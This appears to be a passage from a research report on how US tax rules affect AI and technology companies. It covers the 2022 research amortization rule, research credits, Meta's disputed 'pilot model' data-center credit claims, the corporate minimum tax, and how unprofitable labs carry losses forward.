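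A sharp drop in the share prices of technology and biotechnology companies in 2022 may also have contributed to the fall, because it made it harder for young companies without profits to raise money. The weighting should correct for some of this, but the main regressions don't separately control for what happened in each industry each year.

The dollar totals are less reliable than the percentages. For all 918 December companies, the economists multiply 0.6% by average assets of $7.5 billion and get a cut of $45.3 million per company, or $41.6 billion in total. But they put average research spending at $304 million, and 4.5% of that is only $13.7 million per company, or $12.6 billion in total. The first method inflates the total because very large companies raise average assets but spend a smaller share of their assets on research. The economists' headline figure, an $18.0 billion cut by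 the most research-intensive companies, comes from the same kind of multiplication. In an earlier draft, Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024) put it at $12.2 billion.

The comparison also had to end after one year, because the other companies came under the rule in 2023. It covers no private companies, so it leaves out most startups and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. And it uses the research spending in companies' accounts, which can change if a company reclassifies its costs. In SIEPR's *American innovation got slammed*, Lester herself suggested reclassification as a short-term option for companies.

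The study found no sign that the rule made companies drop their least useful research, which would be another possible defense of the rule. It tested this by comparing companies with stronger and weaker patent records, but had no data on which projects each company cut.

### Did the rule cause the tech layoffs?

Quartz argued that the rule helped cause more than 500,000 layoffs at technology companies. Its evidence was mainly the timing of the layoffs and examples of companies that had cut staff.

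The tax treatment of research can change how much research a company does. With expensing, an engineer paid $200,000 costs a profitable company $158,000 after tax. Under the 2022 rule, the first-year cost was $195,800. Axios' *A 2017 law comes back to haunt startups in 2024* (2024) describes how the cybersecurity lab CTM Insights spent most of its profits on the resulting tax, then stopped developing new technology and lived off licensing its existing technology. Axios found that self-funded startups were suffering most and that venture-backed startups had so far been less affected.

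But the number is far too high. The $41.6 billion total from Cowx and colleagues is probably inflated, but even if all of it would have gone to engineers earning $200,000, it comes to 208,000 jobs across every industry, not just technology. If half would have gone to pay, a more typical share for research, it comes to 104,000. Private companies would add to this, but critics of the rule had much lower estimates. ITIF's *R&D Amortization Rule in 2017 Tax Law Will Cut U.S. Growth* (2021) forecast a loss of 48,000 jobs, and The Pragmatic Engineer cites an estimate of about 20,000.

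Large technology companies had the cash to pay the tax, and companies like them generally maintained their research in 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that the rule may have reduced engineering hiring but was probably not the main reason for the layoffs, and points instead to the end of near-zero interest rates.

If the earlier rule had been the main cause of job losses, jobs should have recovered strongly after expensing returned in 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, down 1.7% from their peak of 664,300 in November 2022, so employment had neither collapsed nor rebounded. These figures exclude the many software engineers who work in other industries, and they do not show how many people lost one job and found another.

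Young developers have fared much worse, but the tax rule doesn't explain this well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records for millions of US workers. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, although the tax rule applied to engineers of every age. The gap also kept widening after expensing returned, and it remains when the economists exclude technology companies.

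The tax rule could still have played some part earlier. In a follow-up note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that once they account for what was happening at each employer, the decline linked to AI becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other factors, and they examine interest rates but not the tax rule.

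Nobody seems to have measured the rule's effect on software or AI companies separately. The closest evidence is from Cowx and colleagues, who found that research fell more in research-intensive industries, which include software, electronics and chemicals, than in others. That supports the idea that the rule hurt software companies, but it doesn't measure job losses.

### What research credits do

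A credit lowers the cost of research permanently, and economists have studied credits for much longer than the timing of deductions. SIEPR cites work on the US credit in the 1980s that found each dollar of credit led to more than a dollar of extra research. Cowx and colleagues also cite less encouraging studies, which found that credits mostly affect where companies do research or what kind they do.

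The best-known cross-country estimate comes from *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), in which Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen compared nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. They found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by about 1% in the first year and nearly 10% in the long run. The effect grows over time because companies need time to hire people and start projects.

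The US rule raised the cost of research by 4.5%, which by this estimate would reduce research by about 0.5% in the first year and 4% to 5% eventually. Cowx and colleagues found a 4.5% fall in the first year alone. Either the shortage of cash made companies react much faster than usual, or part of the fall had another cause. By the same estimate, restoring expensing will eventually raise research by 4% to 5%, which equals a few weeks of growth at an AI developer that doubles its research budget in a year.

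The strongest evidence that tax credits can increase research comes from Britain. In 2008, the government extended its tax relief for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, partly by raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. A company that qualified could deduct 175% of its research costs, compared with 130% for a large company, and could take cash instead if it was making a loss. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies whose 2007 assets were just below or just above the new limit. Companies on either side should have been very similar, and in 2007 they did not yet have a reason to adjust their assets to qualify.

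The companies just below the limit did much more research afterward. Estimates in the 2016 working paper imply that a 10% fall in cost raised research by about 26%. These companies also obtained more patents, with no sign of a drop in quality. The version published in 2023 found that the effect on patents lasted up to seven years and that companies working on similar technology also patented more.

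The authors think the response was so large because companies of this size often struggle to finance research. This explanation fits the pattern of cuts in the United States in 2022. It also means the result should apply better to a small AI startup than to a hyperscaler or a lab that can raise billions of dollars from investors.

In the United States, though, small companies with losses get less from the tax breaks than they are worth on paper. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' confidential tax returns from 2012 to 2016, which its authors could follow as staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The corporate rate was then 35%, and the deduction and credit together were worth an average of 41 cents per dollar of research on paper. After delays in using the tax breaks, companies realized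 36 cents, but young, small companies with losses realized only 23 cents.

The delay came more from the credit than from the deduction. Companies used 97% of the value of their research deductions in the year they claimed them, but only 56% of the value of their credits. A US credit that pays no cash to companies without taxable profit comes too late for many of the companies most likely to respond, so it can't be expected to repeat the British result.

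### When the money goes into pay

Research spending can rise faster than the amount of research done. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes to pay and the number of trained scientists can't grow quickly. He compared federal research spending with scientists' earnings and found that more spending raised their pay, especially in fields tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that studies that ignore this rise in pay may overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%.

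Goolsbee studied direct government spending rather than tax credits, but a credit also gives companies more money to compete for the same people. The problem is probably worse in frontier AI, where companies compete for a very small number of experienced researchers. Fortune (2025) describes Meta offering "lucrative packages" to recruit elite AI scientists from competitors such as OpenAI. If a tax break pays for part of a higher offer and the scientist would otherwise have done similar work at OpenAI, total AI research hardly changes.

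This applies less to ordinary engineers. Fortune reports that job postings for machine-learning engineers were above their pre-pandemic level in 2025 but below their 2022 peak, so companies could probably have hired more of them without driving up pay much. Over several years, high pay also draws more people into the field.

Competition for staff is another reason not to apply the British estimate to a whole industry. A company just below the size limit could use its tax relief to hire researchers from a company just above it. The comparison would then show a large effect even if the total number of researchers stayed the same. The US comparison for 2022 has a similar problem, since companies that could still expense their research may have hired people let go by companies that could not.

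Computing power can be scarce in the same way. If chip makers can't increase production this year, part of a research subsidy for all AI labs will go to higher prices for chips or rented computing. One lab can still get more computing by outbidding another, but more generous tax treatment can increase the total for AI labs only once suppliers expand or if it draws chips away from other uses.

Higher pay for AI researchers also affects universities, nonprofit institutes and government agencies, some of which hire from the same pool for safety work. These employers generally pay no corporate income tax, so a deduction or an ordinary credit doesn't help them. Goolsbee made a similar point about companies without federal funding, which had to pay their scientists more when the government increased its research spending. A tax break for all corporate AI research could therefore make independent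 safety research more expensive, even while making it cheaper inside the labs.

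## Which AI costs earn the US research credit?

A company can usually claim the research credit on the pay of the engineers who train an AI model and on the computers it rents for the training, but normally not on computers it buys. Meta has nevertheless claimed the credit on AI chips, on the theory that its data centers are experiments.

Congress set out the rules for the credit in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*. The work must pass a four-part test, and only certain costs of that work count.

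### The four-part test

To qualify, research has to meet all of these conditions:

- The company can treat the cost as a research cost when it takes its deduction. The 2025 tax law limited this to domestic research, according to the accounting firm Crowe's *Domestic R&E Deduction Returns Under Section 174A*.
- The purpose is to discover information that is "technological in nature."
- The company intends to use the information in a new or improved product, process, technique, formula, invention or piece of software, either to sell or for its own business.
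- "Substantially all" of the work is a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

The IRS's *Research Expenditures* (2014), a set of final regulations with commentary, gives the threshold for "substantially all" as 80% of the research activities, measured by cost or another reasonable yardstick. The same commentary notes that a company must itself be uncertain about how to make the product or what the right design is, but it doesn't have to succeed or seek knowledge beyond what skilled people in the field already have.

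An AI developer that tries out architectures and training methods for a new model should pass this test easily. Running the finished model for customers is less likely to qualify, because Congress excluded research after commercial production begins. It also excluded adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, copying an existing product from public information, and any research that someone else pays for. Software that a company writes mainly for internal use generally doesn't count either, but an exception for software used in qualifying research should cover a lab's training tools. A later section covers the exclusions that affect safety testing.

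### Four kinds of cost

Wages count for employees who do the research and for those who directly supervise or support it. If substantially all of an employee's work qualifies, the company can count the whole salary.

Pay can include stock options. In 2013, Meta claimed $4.1 billion of options exercised by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as a research expense, arguing that he had helped invent software such as Facebook's News Feed. The IRS is trying to recover the resulting $355 million in tax savings, according to the New York Times report that Heer quotes.

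Supplies count toward the credit if the company uses them in the research. Congress defined supplies as tangible property other than land, improvements to land, and property "of a character subject to the allowance for depreciation." Chemicals and scrap metal are supplies, but a server that a company will run for five years ordinarily isn't, because it is depreciable.

Payments to another person for the right to use computers in qualifying research count too, under regulations that Congress left to the Treasury.

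A company that hires outsiders to do research can count 65% of what it pays them toward the credit. The share rises to 75% for payments to a nonprofit research consortium that works for several unrelated companies.

### What an extra dollar earns

Companies can choose between two formulas. Under the simplified one, the credit is 14% of this year's qualifying costs above half the average of the previous three years:

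credit = 14% × (this year's costs − ½ × average of the previous three years)

A company that spends the same amount every year gets a credit of 7% of its qualifying costs, and a company whose spending is growing gets a higher percentage. Suppose an AI lab's qualifying costs were $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion in the last three years, and are $8 billion this year. Half of the three-year average is $1.17 billion. The credit is 14% of the remaining $6.83 billion of this year's costs, which comes to $957 million, or 12% of the full $8 billion.

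These percentages overstate the incentive to do more research, because extra spending this year raises the base for the next three. Each extra dollar adds a third of a dollar to the three-year average and so a sixth of a dollar to the base, which reduces the credit by 2.33 cents in each of those years. For an extra $100 million of qualifying costs:

| Year | Change in credit | Present value at 8% |
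|---|---|---|
| This year | +$14.00 million | +$14.00 million |
| Next year | −$2.33 million | −$2.16 million |
| Year after | −$2.33 million | −$2.00 million |
| Third year after | −$2.33 million | −$1.85 million |
| Total | +$7.00 million | +$7.99 million |

The extra dollar therefore earns about 8 cents of credit. The company's research deduction falls by the same amount, which reduces the benefit to about 6.3 cents. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) notes that a company can instead elect a reduced credit. At a 21% tax rate, the result is the same.

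Most companies avoided this cut from 2022 to 2024. Crowe explains that the 2017 tax law applied the cut only to the extent that the credit exceeded the year's deduction for the same research, which rarely happened. The 2025 tax law brought back expensing but also restored the full cut, which made the credit itself slightly less generous.

The simplified credit is less generous to new companies. If a company had no qualifying costs in at least one of the previous three years, the credit is a flat 6% of its current qualifying costs. An extra dollar of these costs in a company's first year earns 6 cents but reduces its fourth-year credit by 2.33 cents, leaving about 4 cents before the cut in deductions.

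The regular formula gives 20% of research costs above a base tied to the company's average revenue over the previous four years. The base can't be less than half of this year's research costs, so the credit can't exceed 10% of them. A lab that spends heavily on research compared with its revenue will usually be at that limit. An extra dollar of research then earns it 10 cents, or 7.9 cents after the cut in deductions, and does little to raise its base in later years. The lab in the example would still choose the simplified formula because it gives 12% of total costs rather than at most 10%, even though the regular formula would give more for the next dollar. A company that elects the simplified formula needs the Treasury's consent to stop using it.

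Under the simplified formula, the cost classes compare as follows:

| What the company pays for | Share that counts | Net value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Wages for qualifying research | 100% | 6.3 cents |
| Supplies used in the research | 100% | 6.3 cents |
| Rented computers used in the research | 100% | 6.3 cents |
| Research by an outside firm | 65% | 4.1 cents |
| Its own servers, or depreciation on them | 0% | 0 |

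### Renting and owning

If a lab spends an extra $1 billion renting computers for qualifying training runs, the credit is worth about $63 million, provided the lab owes enough tax to use it. If it buys $1 billion of servers for the same runs, it normally gets no credit and gains only the $26 million from expensing. The servers' yearly depreciation doesn't qualify either, because it isn't in any of the credit's four classes.

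When a lab rents servers, both tax breaks can apply to the same machines, since the cloud company expenses the servers and the lab claims the credit on the rent. The rent also covers the cloud company's electricity, staff and profit, so the lab effectively gets a credit on those costs too. None of them would count if the lab ran the servers itself.

This favors labs that rent chips over companies that build their own data centers, but not by enough to decide whether a developer should rent or build. A developer that keeps thousands of chips busy for years may well save more than 6% by avoiding the cloud company's profit margin. Many labs also have no taxable profit yet, so they have to wait to use the credit, as the next section explains.

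The rule for rented computers has two limits. Only use in research counts, so a lab has to separate its training runs from the computing it uses to serve customers. A company must also subtract from its rent whatever others pay it for the use of "substantially identical" property. If a hyperscaler rents $3 billion of servers from a smaller provider for its own research, while customers pay it $10 billion to use the same kind of server, it can't count any of the $3 billion. This second limit may not affect a lab that sells access to its models, because the lab has a decent argument that it is selling a service and not the use of a computer.

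A company also could not easily get around the rules by moving its servers into a subsidiary and renting them back, because the credit rules treat companies under common control as a single taxpayer.

A hyperscaler that trains models in its own data centers thus gets the credit for its engineers' wages but, on the usual reading of the rules, not for its largest research expense.

### Meta's "pilot models"

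On September 30, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta classifies its AI data centers as "pilot models," meaning test versions of a product, and claims the research credit for the chips inside as research supplies. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) summarizes the report, which drew on securities filings and four people with knowledge of Meta's operations. Meta began claiming the credit for data centers about two years earlier. Two of the people said Meta labels chips bound for AI data centers differently from those for standard ones, and one said some of Meta's finance staff doubted the approach would survive an IRS review. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the plan and has since pitched it to other companies.

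Meta's research credits have grown quickly:

| Year | Credit |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.7 billion |
| 2024 | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $3.9 billion |

These totals cover all of Meta's research, and the filings do not show how much of the credit came from data centers. The salaries of Meta's engineers would earn a large credit, but the increase is hard to explain with salaries alone. If Meta used the simplified formula throughout, it would need at least $23 billion a year in additional qualifying costs to earn a credit $3.2 billion higher than in 2023. By comparison, Meta says it invested $200 billion in research and development over five years, an average of $40 billion a year. Hardware probably accounts for a good part of the growth, unless the later figures include claims for earlier years.

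If the claim holds up, an extra $10 billion of chips would reduce Meta's tax by about $1.1 billion in the first year, after the cut in deductions. Later reductions in the credit would bring the lasting gain down to about $630 million. That is on top of the $260 million from expensing, so the credit would more than triple the tax benefit of buying the chips.

Since the 2025 tax law, a company can claim the credit on chips without accepting a slower deduction. The credit covers only costs that the company also treats as research for the deduction, and in 2024 it had to deduct those costs over five years. Ordinary equipment qualified for a 60% first-year write-off that year. By the calculations used earlier, giving up that write-off would have cost about 2.5 cents per dollar of chips, while the credit was worth about 8 cents. A company can now deduct both research and equipment costs immediately.

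Meta has told investors that it might lose. Its reserve for tax positions that the IRS could challenge rose from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years, and the first factor it lists is uncertainty over research credits. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each report research credits of more than $1 billion a year, but according to the Times, none of them has flagged the credit as a risk. Meta's reserve covers all of its uncertain tax positions, so it isn't an estimate of what the company would owe on its data centers. Meta has other large disputes with the IRS, including a Tax Court case over a bill of nearly $16 billion (Law360, *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*).

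Meta declined to tell the Times what made its data centers experimental. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that "like other companies that invest at this scale," Meta uses incentives that Congress established decades ago. Meta has also said that the facilities require real experimentation, according to *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (Gioino, 2026).

In mid-October, Ron Wyden and six other Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee wrote to Zuckerberg, asking him to say by October 31 how much of each year's credit was for microchips, computing equipment and other data center materials. They argued that the claim violated "the spirit and, potentially, the letter" of the law (Common Dreams, *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions*, 2026). The senators had only public information, and they admitted that "it remains unclear exactly how" Meta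 had reduced its tax by that much (Ehsan, *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion*, 2026). They also cited one measure by which Meta could account for more than 10% of all US research credits.

One of the seven, Peter Welch, wrote separately to the IRS commissioner to ask how large technology companies use the credit. Wu (2026) reported in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny* that a bipartisan group of House lawmakers was also involved. Meta had not publicly answered the senators by October 15, and on October 23 it still had a week to do so.

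### Can a working data center be an experiment?

The definition of supplies excludes depreciable property, which is an obstacle to Meta's argument. The 2014 regulations offer a way past it by defining a pilot model as any representation of a product that a company makes "to evaluate and resolve uncertainty" about the product during its development. A pilot model can be fully functional, and what happens to it afterward doesn't matter.

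In one of the IRS examples, a manufacturer spends $5 million on a working aircraft to test a new design for vertical takeoff, and the full amount is a research cost even though the manufacturer later sells the aircraft. In another, a company builds several test models of a product and then uses one in its own business, and the cost of all of them still qualifies. Meta can argue that a data center with a new design is like the aircraft, and that its cost still qualifies if Meta later uses it to train models or serve customers.

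These regulations cover the deduction, which is linked to the credit. If the cost of a pilot model is a research cost rather than the price of a depreciable asset, a company can argue that the materials in it are supplies. The Tax Adviser's *More positive news for taxpayers with pilot model supply expenses* (2019) describes how makers of car parts have won on similar grounds. TG Missouri paid outside toolmakers to build molds for parts such as steering wheels, and bore the risk that a mold wouldn't work. The IRS argued that the molds were depreciable because they were no different from ordinary production molds. The Tax Court sided with the company in 2009. In 2018, just before trial, the IRS gave up a similar case against TSK of America over $9.3 million of tools.

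Both cases help Meta less than they appear to. TG Missouri sold its molds to customers, and a company doesn't normally depreciate what it makes to sell, whereas Meta keeps its data centers and uses them for years. The TSK case produced no court opinion, so it doesn't bind the IRS in other disputes.

The IRS regulations also contain an example that seems to weaken Meta's case. An aircraft manufacturer spends $5 million on a test bed for developing its aircraft. None of that is a research cost, because the company wasn't uncertain about the test bed's design. If it had spent $50,000 of the total resolving doubts about the design, only that $50,000 would qualify. A data center that Meta builds to train AI models resembles this test bed, because even highly experimental models don't make the building or the chips experimental.

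Meta could reply that the data center itself involves uncertainty. In its commentary, the IRS accepts that a new test bed can be a pilot model if the company built it to resolve uncertainty about the test bed itself. Ehsan argues on Meta's behalf that nobody has previously solved the cooling, power and networking problems of gigawatt computing clusters.

Even then, Meta would have to show that the uncertainty extends to the chips. When a product as a whole doesn't qualify, the regulations apply the test to each component, and uncertainty about one component doesn't make the others qualify. In another IRS example, a company installs an experimental compressor blade on an existing type of aircraft engine. The costs of making and installing the blade qualify, but the cost of the engine doesn't. By the same reasoning, if Meta is uncertain only about whether a new cooling system will work, the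 cost of that system could qualify, but the cost of thousands of standard Nvidia chips wouldn't.

Boeing objected to this component rule when the IRS proposed it, arguing that the parts of an aircraft are so closely integrated that only a flight test of the whole aircraft can show whether the design is safe. Meta could make the same argument about a cluster whose network might fail only when every chip is running. The IRS kept the rule but agreed that the cost of testing how a new component works with existing ones can qualify. That cost would still be far less than the cost of all the chips.

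The credit also has stricter conditions than the deduction. A company can deduct research costs after production begins if it is still uncertain about the product, but the credit excludes research after commercial production begins. To win, Meta must therefore show both that a data center was a pilot model for the deduction and that the chips were supplies used in qualifying research, not equipment for a business that was already running.

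ITEP's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* objects more broadly that the credit is for finding answers "not already known", not for whatever equipment a technology company needs. That describes the credit's purpose better than it describes the legal test, which lets a company claim the credit for learning things that experts elsewhere already know.

From what is public, Meta's claim looks weak for standard chips in a data center that soon goes into ordinary use. It is much stronger for the pay of engineers who design new cooling and power systems, and for prototypes built to test them. Ehsan guesses that the dispute is about the engineers' pay, since the law excludes buildings and servers, but the Times reported that Meta is claiming the credit for the chips themselves.

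The strength of the claim also depends on how many data centers Meta treats as pilots. Moeller, Sadler and Norton (2014), in *Prototypes and Depreciable Property*, noted that the proposed regulations left open where experimentation ends and production begins, and the IRS declined to draw a clear line in the final version. The first site with a new design might be an experiment, but a fifth copy would be hard to defend as one. Meta could answer that each site is larger than the last and raises new problems. In a similar IRS example, a manufacturer lengthens a fuselage by 40 feet and the result counts as a new product. But the $1 million that qualifies in that example paid for developing and evaluating designs, not for producing fuselages.

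## Which AI companies can use the tax breaks?

A deduction cuts a company's tax bill only if the company has profit to subtract it from. Microsoft and Meta earn enough to use most of their write-offs immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet made an annual profit, so a large part of what they deduct today will save tax only in a later year, if at all. Companies that borrow to build data centers and rent them out may pay less tax if they decline the immediate write-off.

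### What the largest companies pay

Faler reports that Microsoft's current tax, the tax it owes for the year, fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in the year to June 2026, even though its income rose sharply. Most of the tax not included in that $2.5 billion is postponed, as the first section explained.

Meta reported a tax rate of 2% for the first nine months of 2026, on $53.5 billion of pre-tax income. This is a different measure from Gardner's 2.44% for Microsoft. It is the tax rate in the company's accounts, which includes postponed tax as well as current tax, so expensing a server hardly changes it. Meta's rate was low because a change to the minimum tax gave it a one-off benefit of $8.03 billion. Gioino calculates that the rate would otherwise have been about 17%.

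Meta's federal tax payments are a better guide to what it gained from the 2025 tax law. It paid $2.8 billion for 2025, down from $9.6 billion for 2024, on roughly the same profit, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026). Its research credits, including the disputed ones for AI chips, rose by $1.9 billion over the same period. Meta keeps that $1.9 billion for good if the IRS accepts the claims, so up to 28% of the fall in its tax could be permanent. Much of the rest is probably temporary, because equipment write-offs taken now leave smaller deductions for later, and the catch-up deductions for 2022–2024 research returned tax that Meta had paid early.

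Amazon and Alphabet also received large tax breaks. *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year* (Groz, 2026) reports Gardner's estimate that these two, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together received $83 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, about 40% of the total for all corporations. Before 2025, no company had received more than $5.2 billion in a year, and all six received far more than that in 2025. The estimate counts postponed tax as a tax break, so it overstates what the Treasury will eventually lose.

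Three Democratic senators wrote to Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet in September 2026 to ask how much each had deducted for AI and data centers, a figure companies don't have to publish.

### Why corporate tax receipts fell

By September 2026, federal corporate tax payments were down 25%, or $96 billion, from a year earlier, after a 15% fall the year before. Microsoft's current tax fell by $11.6 billion in its latest financial year, equal to about an eighth of the $96 billion drop, though the two periods don't match exactly.

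AI spending isn't the only cause of the fall in corporate tax receipts. The 2017 tax law imposed a one-time charge on companies' overseas profits and let them pay it over eight years. Many made their last payment in 2025, so receipts would have fallen in 2026 even without new tax breaks. The Trump administration's tariffs also complicate the comparison, because companies paid them and then received refunds after the Supreme Court struck them down. Faler notes that nobody can yet say how much of the fall is due to AI, since large companies pay in quarterly installments with little explanation. Forecasters have to wait for the annual returns to find out.

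Some of the lost revenue will come back as the write-offs run out, but the cost could be higher than Congress expected. In the second quarter of 2026, business investment was $178 billion above the Congressional Budget Office's projection, and every extra dollar spent on equipment adds a dollar of first-year deductions.

### The 15% minimum tax

A large company must pay its ordinary tax or 15% of its adjusted book profit, whichever is higher. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* describes this as a cap on the total tax breaks a company can claim.

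The cap has a large exception for accelerated depreciation. The law adjusts book profit for these write-offs, so expensing a server lowers both the regular tax and the minimum tax. A company with $100 billion of book profit and $80 billion of extra first-year write-offs on servers owes the 15% minimum tax on only $20 billion, which comes to $3 billion, or 3% of its book profit.

The law has no such adjustment for research. Companies already subtract research from book profit when they spend the money, so a research deduction normally appears in both calculations in the same year. Brookings' *Do existing tax rules weaken OBBBA’s pro-investment incentives?* warns that expensing research makes a company more likely to owe the minimum tax, because it lowers taxable income and leaves book income unchanged. That is true compared with 2024, when amortization kept taxable income unusually high, but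 expensing by itself only makes the research deduction match the accounts again.

The catch-up deduction for 2022–2024 research, added to the deduction for current research, caused a bigger problem. The older costs had already reduced a company's book profit in earlier years, so deducting them in 2025 lowered its ordinary tax but not its minimum tax.

Suppose a company has $10 billion of adjusted profit, the same amount of taxable income, and $5 billion of old research costs left to deduct:

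| | No catch-up deduction | Catch-up under the original rule | Catch-up after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tax (21%) | $2,100 million | $1,050 million | $1,050 million |
| Minimum tax (15%) | $1,500 million | $1,500 million | $750 million |
| The company pays | $2,100 million | $1,500 million | $1,050 million |

Under the original rule, the minimum tax cancels $450 million of the $1,050 million that the catch-up deduction would otherwise save. The company can claim that $450 million as a credit against its ordinary tax in a later year, but only to the extent that its ordinary tax is then higher than its minimum tax. The credit is therefore worth little to a company that expects to owe the minimum tax every year.

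### Meta and Notice 2026-7

Meta expected to owe the minimum tax. It had recorded its future research deductions as an asset because they would reduce later tax bills, but under the minimum tax, many of them would no longer save it money. In the third quarter of 2025, it therefore wrote down the asset and recorded a non-cash charge of $15.93 billion, which raised its tax rate for the quarter to 87% (Meta, 2025). In that announcement, Meta also told investors to expect much lower federal tax payments because of the same law.

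Trade groups had asked the Treasury for relief. The National Foreign Trade Council proposed letting companies subtract the old research costs from adjusted profit, in a September letter quoted by Thomson Reuters. The Treasury and the IRS allowed this on February 18, 2026, in Notice 2026-7, which refers to "two layers of recovery" for research in the same tax year. The notice also covers certain repairs and intangible assets. Holland & Knight (2026) counts it as the fifth notice on the minimum tax since the end of the Biden administration.

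Meta (2026) responded by recording the $8.03 billion benefit, which reversed about half of the earlier charge. The two entries account for most of the swings in its reported tax rate:

| Quarter | Reported tax rate | Rate without the charge or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 87% | 14% |
| First quarter of 2026 | −23% | 14% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 24% | 24% |

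The National Association of Manufacturers said the Notice would "supercharge" private investment in research, according to Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction*. That's doubtful, since the relief is for research that companies finished paying for by 2024. Democrats replied that the minimum tax had been working as intended when it limited the catch-up deduction. The better argument for the Notice is that companies had paid extra ordinary tax from 2022 to 2024 because they couldn't deduct real research costs, and the original rule would have treated the return of that tax as a new tax break.

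Companies can rely on the Notice right away, but it is interim guidance. Bloomberg Law's *Treasury Plans More Preliminary Guidance on Book-Income Tax* (2026) reported in January that the Treasury expected to propose a full set of rules late in 2026 and complete them in 2027.

None of this helps the loss-making AI labs, which didn't owe the minimum tax in the first place.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic carry losses forward

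OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026).

Anthropic is now much closer to making a profit. Its November 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission shows an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year.

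Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its taxable loss. About $94 billion of the net loss reflects changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing, mainly because investors now think the company is worth more. A company ordinarily can't deduct these changes. The operating loss is closer to the taxable loss, but the two still differ, partly because a company generally deducts stock pay when employees receive the shares, at their value on that day. A successful stock market listing can therefore produce a very large deduction in one year.

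A company can carry a tax loss forward without a time limit, but the government pays no interest on it. The 2017 tax law also lets old losses cancel only 80% of a later year's taxable income. If a lab has $10 billion of old losses and then makes a taxable profit of $10 billion, it can deduct $8 billion, pay $420 million in tax on the rest, and keep the other $2 billion of losses for the following year. Even a lab whose past losses far exceed its taxable profit pays at least 4.2% of that profit in tax.

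The 80% limit doesn't apply to deductions for the current year. If a hyperscaler makes $10 billion and deducts $10 billion for servers in the same year, it owes no ordinary tax.

In the earlier example, a machine costs $100 and brings in $110 a year later. A profitable company that expenses the machine earns 10% after tax. A start-up with no other income has nothing to deduct the $100 from, so it carries the loss into the next year, when it can deduct only $88, or 80% of that year's $110 of income. It pays $4.62 in tax on the remaining $22 and keeps $105.38, a return of 5.4%. The $12 of unused losses will save it another $2.52 if it has enough other profit later.

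Expensing is also worth less to a company that isn't yet profitable, because deductions under the ordinary schedule build up before its first profit. Suppose a lab buys $10 billion of servers and has no taxable profit until the third tax year. At an 8% discount rate, expensing is worth at most about $66 million to the lab, compared with $260 million for a company with profits from the start. If the lab has no taxable profit until the sixth year, expensing is worth nothing to it.

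A company that owes too little income tax to use its research credits must also wait, and can carry them forward for up to 20 years. Start-ups with less than $5 million of revenue are an exception, and can use up to $500,000 of credit a year against payroll tax. That could pay for two engineers at a small AI company, but a frontier lab is far too large to qualify.

### A lab inside a profitable company

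Google's AI lab, DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, which can deduct the lab's costs from its advertising profits in the same year. OpenAI has no such parent. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but a company must own at least 80% of another to deduct the other's losses from its own profits.

If OpenAI had been a division of a profitable company in 2025, a taxable loss the size of its operating loss would have saved the group $4.4 billion in tax that year. As an independent company, OpenAI has to wait until it has taxable profits to offset. If it uses the whole loss five years later, the saving has a present value of $3 billion at an 8% discount rate. The delay costs it about $1.4 billion, or 4% of what it spent in 2025.

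Selling the company only partly solves the problem. After a change of ownership, the law caps the old losses a company can use each year at its value multiplied by an interest rate that the IRS publishes. At 3.5%, a struggling start-up worth $200 million could use $7 million of its losses a year, even if it had lost $500 million. The cap would hardly matter to Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, because it could use almost $34 billion a year.

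### Renting from an owner with profits

A lab can avoid much of this problem by renting. If a profitable company buys the $100 machine and charges the start-up $110 in rent at the end of the year, the owner earns its 10% after tax. The start-up breaks even if the machine brings in $110, because it can deduct the rent from that year's income. If it bought the machine itself, it would need about $112.90 in income from it to earn 10%, even if it could use its leftover losses a year later.

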